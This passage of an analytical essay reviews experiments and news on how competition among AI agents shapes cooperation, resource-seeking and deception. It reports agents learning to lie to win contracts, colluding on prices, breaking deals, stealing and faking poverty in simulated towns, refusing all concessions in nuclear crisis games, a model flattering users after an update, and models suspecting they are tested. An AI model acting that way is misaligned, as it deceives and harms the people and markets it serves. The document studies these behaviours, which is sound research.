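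That answer clarifies the definition, but the danger remains because an agent that could destroy everything could also threaten to. Other readers asked for better support for the 80% figure, and nobody produced a model. After tens of billions of years, cosmic expansion will completely protect distant groups of galaxies from each other, because nothing sent from one will be able to reach another, but it will not protect neighbours within the same group.

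None of this carries over easily to AI systems on Earth. They may share data centres, networks and suppliers, so distance gives them little protection. An agent that stopped competing for computing power would have to rely on contracts, security software and courts.

### Cooperation as a product of competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one system gains all the power, with "AI polytheism", in which many systems compete. He used plankton to question the common fear that harsh competition would turn many AIs into identical maximisers of power and reproduction. Plankton have competed harshly for a very long time in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single type has replaced the rest. Any type that becomes common creates an opportunity for others that exploit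 or resist it, so its advantage shrinks.

Millidge made a similar argument about human values, which also came out of harsh competition. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat lone individuals, so affection and friendship helped people survive. Curiosity and play helped them learn. Anger, and even envy, helped groups punish cheats and stop any one member from becoming too powerful. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. He therefore expects that competing AI systems might develop recognisably similar values. He thinks slack, or freedom from competition, mostly lets values drift at random.

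For this to work, Millidge says, agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. They should also be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing. AI systems may not meet these conditions, because some might be far more powerful than others, and some might be able to work out the best moment to betray an ally. But he notes that a coalition can still restrain a leader that is stronger than any single rival if it is not stronger than all of them together.

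AI systems that cooperated much better than people do might expand more. Millidge argues that empires stopped growing largely because generals rebelled and officials kept the taxes. An AI that could send out copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them would have fewer such problems and could control much more. Over long distances the copies might still drift away from its aims, which would limit how far it could usefully spread.

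Several people who discussed the talk objected that agents can cooperate usefully without caring about others. Companies keep promises and protect their reputations, but a world containing only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer does, whereas a friend might continue. Similarly, an agent that expands in order to write poetry differs from one that expands for its own sake. Competition may determine whether agents cooperate or expand without determining what they want.

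Another commenter pointed out that competition produced cooperation among humans of roughly equal power, but that humans have treated most other species much worse. This follows from Millidge's own conditions, since a chicken cannot punish a farmer or join a coalition against him. In the discussion, Millidge accepted that competition does not always produce goodness and that cooperation among AI systems need not include people.

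## Experiments that put populations of AI agents under selection

Researchers can put a few dozen AI systems into competition and see which kinds remain. Papers on such experiments often use "evolution" both for selection among agents and for learning by a single agent. Learning by a single agent belongs to the redesign term of the Price equation.

### Programs that evolved to use less

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which computer programs copied themselves. Random errors altered some of the copies, and when the memory filled up, Tierra deleted programs to make room, usually the oldest first. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they multiplied faster. Parasites soon appeared that were 45 instructions long and had lost the code for copying, so they used a neighbour's. Later, a 22-instruction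 program evolved that could copy itself without help. Successful lineages filled the memory, but each program used less of it than its ancestors had.

Ray could reverse this tendency by changing one setting, the rule for sharing out processing time. Selection favoured short programs when every program got the same number of processing steps per turn, and long programs when the allowance rose faster than a program's length.

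Language models can evolve in a similar way. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) mainly studies models of about a million parameters or fewer, tiny by current standards. Each model memorizes a text that is also a program for training its successor. The experiment runs the program, which trains a new model on the text, and the new model writes the text out again. Any mistakes in this copy pass to the next generation.

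In one experiment, each of 100 models had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. A model used part of this budget for training and the rest to produce offspring, at one trillion operations each. The original model used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring, two of them exact copies. A mutant that spread through the population used 18.5 trillion for training, which left enough for only 21 offspring, but 12 of them were exact copies. Selection thus favoured using more of a resource when this produced more working descendants. But no model could enlarge its budget, so a tendency to acquire more resources would have given it no advantage.

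Hintze followed a single line of descent, keeping whichever of two children copied itself more accurately and with less computation. The computation needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. In a population selected only for using less computation, a mutant that barely trained its successors took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

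In other populations, the agents copied and mutated their own parameters directly. At the highest mutation rate, most of 100 populations died out, but 12 evolved to switch mutation off. The exact copiers spread because none of their offspring were broken, much as Harris's locked copies outgrow programs that keep redesigning themselves.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues found that a simulated market produced terse agents that were usually wrong. Each run had 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

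Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the market. A language model replaced each one by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor this model knew the rules, and the agents had no memory or feedback, so none of them could plan to do better.

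In the market with fines, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but the first agents were right only 37% of the time. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent could afford 100 tokens per answer, but the first agents used about 310. In either market, an average first-round agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

| Condition (average of ten runs) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
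|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The last row tests whether rewriting prompts changes agents even without selection. In this condition there was no money, and each round two randomly chosen agents were replaced by rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance (p = 0.12 after correcting for the number of tests), but it suggests that the rewriting model tended to make agents more careful.

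If so, as much as half of the 57-point rise under fines may have come from rewriting. The share is probably smaller, since less rewriting could accumulate when the fines bankrupted fewer than one agent per round. Under the token charge, accuracy collapsed to far below the level without selection, so selection must have outweighed any tendency of the rewriting to raise it.

The prompts changed in the expected ways. Under fines, they included instructions to double-check calculations. Under the token charge, one late prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". The token charge also removed most of the variety. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

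### Traits that change together

Accuracy fell in the token market even though no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but used more tokens, so a market that removed wordy agents also removed accurate ones.

The Price equation shows how this works. Suppose an agent's fitness w depends only on the number of tokens it uses, t, and changes by b for each extra token. If q is the agent's accuracy, the selection term for accuracy is

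Cov(w, q) = b × Cov(t, q)

The token charge makes b negative. The covariance of tokens and accuracy is positive, so its product with b is negative and average accuracy falls, even though accuracy has no effect on fitness. Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy across 1,751 agents. The correlation was nearly as strong without selection, so it came from the language model and not from the market. Giving the agents a calculator would probably have weakened it, because they could then have been accurate while using few tokens.

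Tokens were the closest thing in this experiment to a resource that agents could use more or less of. Using more of them brought in no extra money, so charging for them selected for agents that used about half as many, which is the opposite of expansion. Suppose instead that a correct answer earned 1,000 units, a wrong one earned nothing, and tokens still cost 1 unit each. An agent like the average survivor of the fines would then make a profit of about 497 units per round, while one like the average survivor of the token charge would lose 60. Under those payoffs, the same token charge would probably favour heavier use. The team suggests testing markets that price both traits but has not done so.

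Heavy use of a resource could also spread as a correlated trait, but this experiment can't show that selecting for accuracy made agents use more tokens. Under fines, token use rose from 312 to 443, although agents were not rewarded for writing more. Token use also rose without selection, to 383, and the difference between the two final figures was not statistically significant.

These results all come from one model doing one kind of task, and the team adjusted some settings after a pilot run. The agents never traded, communicated or competed for the same customers. One agent could not take anything from another, so the experiment provides little evidence about conflict.

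### Keeping the richest half

An earlier experiment selected agents for wealth. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. If everyone gives, everyone gets richer, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its own units. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models that are now long out of date.

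The outcome depended on the model. Average wealth grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly with GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away between 50% and 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

Selection for wealth sometimes favoured generosity. In six generations of Claude's best run, the agents that survived had been more generous than those eliminated. Donors could see how the recipient and its earlier partners had behaved, so a stingy agent was likely to receive less. When donors could see only one step back instead of three, cooperation increased less. This is an example of the fifth condition, because agents that kept too much lost more in donations than they saved.

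Punishment helped only if agents used it sparingly. In a second version, a donor could punish a recipient by giving up some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and were somewhat wealthier on average than without the option. Gemini agents punished in about 14% and ended up much poorer.

Some of these changes may not be due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias could explain part of the trend, but they had no condition without selection to measure it. Their agents also knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it. Each population ran on a single model, so nobody tested whether a few stingy GPT-4o agents would have got rich among generous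 Claude agents. That would have been a better test of whether takers can spread.

### Agents that learn to win

Competition can also change agents without removing any of them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In each, two bidders received private profiles of their real abilities, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose between them based only on what they wrote. A second copy of GPT-4o, which could see the profiles, counted false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

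The table gives the results for agents that had no instructions about deception, before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Contracts won | Sessions with any deception | Turns with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 54% to 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
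| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 44% to 56% |

Every model won more contracts and deceived more. But the agents were already deceiving in at least 84% of sessions before they had learned anything, so competition strengthened an existing habit. The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means one that rare alternatives can't displace from a population. This experiment had no population and only one round of rewriting, so it couldn't test whether deception meets that definition.

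When Ying and colleagues told agents to develop honest strategies instead, Gemini still won every contract. The agents kept making deceptive claims, though. Gemini and Kimi did so in fewer turns, but the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with under four when agents had no guidance. Deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all its bids after learning to deceive and 67% after learning to be honest, both far above the 11% to 22% that agents won without any rewriting.

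The client never found out whether a winner could do the work, and liars did not lose their reputation. Under Harris's model, deception would also spread in these conditions. In a market with refunds, reviews or lawsuits, agents might learn to lie less through the same learning process.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In some runs, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. This process selected among messages, and each model learned from the selected ones, but no model replaced another.

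The training worked, though the gains were small. The largest was on social media, where the trained Qwen beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, and Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

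Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% after training, but the trained model sold hardly any more than the original, so training may have made it less accurate for reasons unrelated to winning customers. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the effect of selection from the effect of training itself, as the condition without selection did in the arithmetic market. The audience's preferences were at least partly realistic, because people shown Llama's sales pitches in pairs preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

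Competing sellers can also learn not to undercut each other. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested two GPT-5.2 agents that set prices for competing products. They could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate. Both followed the same strategic advice, which a language model rewrote three times based on their results in four markets. Prices were above the competitive level even before the first rewrite. After the rewrites, prices were steadier, and each agent's profit was closer to what it would have earned if a single company had controlled both products. The agents' combined profit did not change significantly. The pattern also held in four new markets.

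The final advice included keeping a steady discount below the competitor's price and avoiding identical prices. In an earlier version, agents were advised to follow a competitor's prices upwards. No selection among agents took place, since both always had the same advice. Sharing advice also made collusion easier to learn, because the model that rewrote it was tasked with raising the sellers' combined profit. Real competitors would normally want advice that helped them at the other's expense, unless they bought it from the same supplier.

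Collusion is close to the opposite of expansion. A colluding seller keeps its price high and gives up customers it could have taken from its competitor. This earns it more money, so learning to maximise profit can make an agent less inclined to expand.

### Taking as an inherited trait

No published experiment appears to have made AI agents' disposition to acquire resources heritable and then let selection act on it. In most of the experiments above, agents could not take resources from one another or invest their earnings in further growth.

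The experiment closest to this question is probably the one in *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which simulates a small society of hunter-gatherers with GPT-5-mini. Agents can gather plants, hunt, share food, rob and fight. Each has one of four moral types, which its children inherit exactly. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their family, reciprocal agents about those who share their concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. Each run began with two agents of each type and lasted up to 80 steps.

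At least one selfish agent survived to the end in only 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 8 for kin-focused agents, 10 for reciprocal agents and 12 for universal ones. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed one another because they saw each other as dangerous competitors. Hawks in the hawk-dove game also harm one another when they compete.

This is some evidence against the idea that selection always rewards taking from others, but the selfish type had another handicap. It did not look after its children, and newborn agents usually needed food from a parent to survive. Kin-focused agents also treated strangers as means to an end, but they fed their children, and with plentiful food they survived in six of eight runs, more often than any other type. An agent that takes from strangers to support a growing family might therefore do well. With two founders of each type, luck mattered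 a great deal. Because Zhou and colleagues allowed no mutation, no lineage could become greedier over time.

Other experiments have some of the elements such a test would need. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), agents inherited a sentence describing how selfish or cooperative they were. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The game rewards agents with points, so they had nothing to seize or invest. The agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gathered energy and reproduced, but few of them died, which left little room for selection.

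In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents earn money by helping to solve problems, and their wealth acts as fitness. Richer agents last longer and are more likely to have altered successors. In one run, the agents that carried out the work had many descendants, while those that planned it or searched the literature had few. Because agents became rich by being useful to others, the market selected for useful ways of solving problems, and the lineages that grew need not have been more inclined to seek money than those that shrank.

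Selection did favor conquest in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to evolve programs for Core War. In this game, programs fight for control of a simulated computer by making their opponents crash. Each new program had to compete with all its predecessors, and separate runs produced programs that behaved increasingly alike. Their aggression is unsurprising, because the aim of the game is to be the last program running.

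The arithmetic market would need only a few changes to test acquisition directly. Agents could spend their balance on the right to answer an extra question each round, and their inherited prompts could make some more willing to buy than others. All agents would need to be equally accurate, so that acquisitiveness couldn't spread just because it was correlated with accuracy. The result would probably depend on the price. If the right cost 300 units and earned 60 per round after expenses, a buyer would recover its money in five rounds, and eager buyers should spread as long as they kept enough in reserve. At a price of 2,000, no buyer could recover its money within 25 rounds, and selection should favour agents that didn't buy.

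## How AI agents behave in simulated worlds with scarce resources

Competition can select for resource-seeking only if AI agents differ in how strongly they seek resources. Several research groups have put current models into simulated towns, crises and businesses with scarce resources. Their results give a rough idea of how strongly the models already seek resources and how much they differ.

### A town whose residents value power

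*Human Values Matter* simulated a town with three factories and 25 residents, each resident run by GPT-4o. Each resident needs about one unit of cash a day and starts with seven to nine. Every day it can work at a factory and share the output equally with the other workers there. It can also send messages, give cash away, pay to add a new resident, propose a merger between factories, or attack somebody.

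A successful attack eliminates the victim and gives the attacker all the victim's cash, while a failed attack has no penalty. An attacker has a 50% chance of beating an equally rich resident and an 88% chance of beating one who is two units poorer. Unless other residents retaliate, these rules nearly guarantee the fourth of the five conditions, that taking gains an agent more than it loses.

The team varied the agents' values by adding a few sentences to their prompts, based on ten basic human values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Some prompts told agents that they valued "power and control over resources, people, and outcomes", and others told them that they rejected power. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o rated power at 3.2 without such instructions, 6.0 when told it valued power and 1.1 when told it rejected power. Without instructions, three models from different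 companies ranged only from 2.5 to 3.6. Questionnaire answers may not predict behavior well, but these scores suggest that operators' prompts could give selection more variation to act on than differences between models do.

GPT-5 then read the logs and counted seven kinds of behaviour. *Human Values Matter* distinguishes power-seeking from self-preservation in other actions as well as attacks. It counts pushing through a merger to control wages as power-seeking and changing factories to avoid starvation as self-preservation. The researchers checked 30 of the labelled log sections by hand and found no errors.

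Telling the AI residents of a simulated town to value power increased power-seeking and betrayal more than any other behaviour. Betrayals rose from about 10% to 30% of all acts of cooperation and betrayal, and the population stayed small. It shrank sharply once somewhere between half and three-quarters of residents had the instruction. Telling residents to reject power did not make the town thrive either, because they enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand. The population collapsed fastest when residents were told to ignore others' needs or to disregard security.

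### Fighting for food and competing for mates

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) kept the instructions the same and varied the environment, the reverse of *Human Values Matter*. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved around a grid with eight sources of food. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn (its upkeep) and died when it ran out. Pasichnyk raised the upkeep from run to run and kept the food supply constant.

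| Upkeep per turn | Attacks | Turns played | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 76 and 85 | 60 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 20 | 1 |

Attacks became rarer as upkeep rose, mainly because agents starved before they could fight. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from 12 or 13% at the lowest upkeep to 9% at the highest. Food was scarce even at the lowest upkeep, where the eight sources produced 24 units per turn and the 16 agents needed 32, so the experiment can't show how these agents behave when food is plentiful. An attack damaged its victim and could remove a competitor, but it gave the attacker no food.

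In another run, agents competed for mates. Eight could propose reproduction and the other eight could accept or refuse. Upkeep was again 2, but no agent attacked in 40 turns. Pasichnyk suggests that the agents treated attacking potential mates or their offspring as counterproductive, and cites the biological theory that competition for mates favours display and courtship. But Darwin also described males fighting over mates, so the theory doesn't clearly predict peace.

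A simpler possible explanation is that agents avoided attacks to save tokens, a second resource they gathered, for reproduction. An attack used one token, while reproduction took three from one parent and five from the other. This run also used a smaller grid, let agents send messages, and was done only once. Repeating it with only reproduction switched off would help to show what stopped the attacks.

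### Five towns, four models

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reported on a much larger simulation by the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a town with more than 40 locations, each with ten agents that had to earn energy to stay alive. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on the same model, and the fifth town had a mixture of models. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Each town ran for 15 days or until all its agents died. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*, and the other figures from the paper.

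| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Crimes as a share of actions | False pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 0.04% (Claude) to 4.2% (Gemini) | 7 |

The models clearly differed, but the crime figures are a weak measure of how much they sought resources. The paper counts 237 crimes in the mixed town, fewer than the blog post does. Only 24 were thefts, and the rest were punches and arson. False pleas of poverty are closer to resource-seeking. An agent would tell others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the town's records showed that it still had some. Claude's town had no crimes but the most false pleas, so the two measures rank the models differently. By contrast, GPT-5-mini's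 agents took too few of the actions that earned energy, and all died within a week.

The agents' surroundings may also have mattered. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. Emergence AI presents this as a sign that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but three crimes are too few to support that. The mixed town also had only two or three agents per model, and agents on the same model could behave very differently. One Gemini agent committed crimes in 7.8% of its actions and another in 0.6%.

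Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. The residents voted to remove one of them, Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The crime count levelled off as agents died, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to those deaths rather than to restraint. The vote is also a small example of the fifth condition failing, since the agents could punish one of the worst offenders.

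Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town and make no statistical claims about the models. They also chose cheaper models over each company's best.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but didn't have to follow through.

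Models could reduce the violence, but no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

The models' aggression depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change.

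These games also made gaining territory part of the task. A player that seized territory may only have been following its instructions, which is not evidence of an expansionist disposition.

### Rival vending machines

Business simulations have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agent starts with $500 and its score is its final bank balance. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email, pay and trade with one another.

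In a July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also moved into wholesaling without being told to. The day after the round, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Results from ordinary safety tests may therefore not carry over to competition.

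The clearest example of an agent seeking control comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs notes that Fable 5 communicated far more with its competitors, which gave it more chances to make deals.

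Results for the same company's models vary widely between settings. In the table below, Anthropic's and OpenAI's model versions change from row to row. Google's model was Gemini 3 Flash in the first two rows, and the July vending round included no Google model.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes as a share of actions in single-model towns | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Crisis games in which the model used nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
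| Agreements broken in the July vending round | 11 | 2 | – |

Anthropic's models are the most peaceful in the first row and the most aggressive in the other two. The change of version may explain some of this, but it is hard to see any one company's models as consistently more acquisitive than another's.

### Playing a part

Language models have learned from many stories about nuclear stand-offs and struggles for survival. When a prompt sets up such a scene, a model may just continue the story, and its behavior would then be weak evidence of how it would act in a routine task such as booking freight.

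The prompts partly support this objection. *Human Values Matter* claims to avoid explicit role-play, but its prompt includes the instruction to "stay fully in character" and repeats it in capitals. Emergence World gave agents tools for punching, stealing and arson, each with a notice that using it was forbidden. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable. He quotes a remark about an "unpredictable reputation" as an example of Gemini's style, but his footnote shows that Claude wrote it while playing that leader.

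But role-play can't easily explain why models given the same role behave differently. In Emergence World, crimes made up 0.07% of the risk researcher agent's actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok-only town. The models may differ in how readily they play along with a story, which would itself be a difference in disposition.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the vending contest knew they were in a simulation. This could bias the results, since a model might behave better because it expects people to check, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. An Andon Labs co-founder replied that people playing a video game know it isn't real, but it is less clear that models can reliably tell the difference. If they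 can't, a model could also mistake a real market for a game. That is a reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't show that models behave the same way in real markets.

Researchers could separate the effect of the story from that of the incentives by keeping the payoffs and changing the setting. Payne's game could become a dispute between two shipping firms over berths in a port, with the same options for gaining and losing ground. If models still never made concessions, nuclear fiction would be an unlikely explanation for their behavior.

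Selection depends less on why an agent behaves acquisitively than on whether the behaviour lasts and passes to its copies. A firm that tells its agent to win by any means puts it in the same competitive situation every day, and anyone who copies the prompt recreates that situation. The acquisitive trait would then depend on both the model and its instructions, and could disappear if someone rewrote the instructions.

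### Why winning is not the same as spreading

None of these studies can show which type of agent would spread, because success did not lead to more copies of the successful type. Residents of Emergence World could vote to create new members, and the mixed town approved one, but the new member never appeared. *Human Values Matter* came closer, because its residents could add newcomers and some runs mixed agents instructed to value power with agents given no such instruction. The paper reports how the whole population fared in those runs, but not which kind of agent lasted longer. A count of each kind would have given some evidence about selection, at least through survival.

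The vending results don't settle the question either. Opus 5 broke more agreements than GPT-5.6 Sol and earned slightly less, but a single round can't show whether the broken agreements cost it money. Honest dealing was evidently compatible with winning in an earlier contest. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while quoting prices honestly to suppliers and paying refunds that Opus 4.7 withheld, although GPT-5.5 did join price cartels.

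Which AI system spreads could depend heavily on the setting. In Payne's games, Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. If these results always held and the winner of each contest replaced the loser, Claude would spread if most contests had no deadline, and GPT-5.2 would spread if most had one. Six games are far too few to establish such a rule, and more games would not show how often AI agents face deadlines in real competition.

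## What decides which deployed AI systems spread

In ordinary use, unlike in most simulations, success leads to more copies. When more people send requests to a model, the company that runs it assigns more computers to it, and it assigns fewer when demand falls. Developers also choose which models to offer, and governments can order a model off the market. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, anyone can make copies that can't be recalled.

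### A flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Developers train models with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes weakened its main signal, which had kept flattery in check. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because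 of the users' response.

User approval thus favoured flattery both in training and when OpenAI chose which version to release. Nobody at the company wanted a flattering model, so this was close to what Darwin called unconscious selection. OpenAI could correct the mistake in about a day because it ran every copy in ChatGPT itself. It also decided to test new models for flattery and, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

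A test for flattery won't catch other traits that users happen to reward. An agent that takes more access than its task requires may please its users because it gets the job done. They may never see the extra access, which is harder to notice than flattery was.

### Users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying subscribers. He said usage would guide how long it stayed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

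GPT-4o stayed available for another six months. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, since only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, and Fortune (2026) describes thousands of messages arriving during a live podcast with Altman, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and most ChatGPT users don't pay. OpenAI's decision to restrict access therefore helped produce the low usage that it later gave as a reason for retiring the model.

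GPT-4o got six extra months in ChatGPT because users who valued its warmth protested its removal, so the model did not have to seek the extension itself. Selection eventually removed it from ChatGPT, but redesign passed on the warmth that had made it popular. OpenAI says that feedback from these users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Businesses tend to choose models for more practical reasons. GitHub dropped GPT-4o from the chat feature of its programming assistant, Copilot, the day before ChatGPT did. Its notice, *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025), recommended GPT-4.1 for its better performance. A model that disappears from one market can survive in others. GitHub kept GPT-4o for completing lines of code, and OpenAI continued to sell it to software developers after February 2026.

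Price also affects which systems spread. Anthropic cut its prices when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the new price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, a job that takes two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs $24. An agent that used twice as many tokens for the same result would cost $48, so customers who compare bills will favor agents that use fewer tokens. The seller has less reason to discourage waste, since it earns more when agents use more tokens.

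### Models that nobody can recall

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the model's weights. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

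| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

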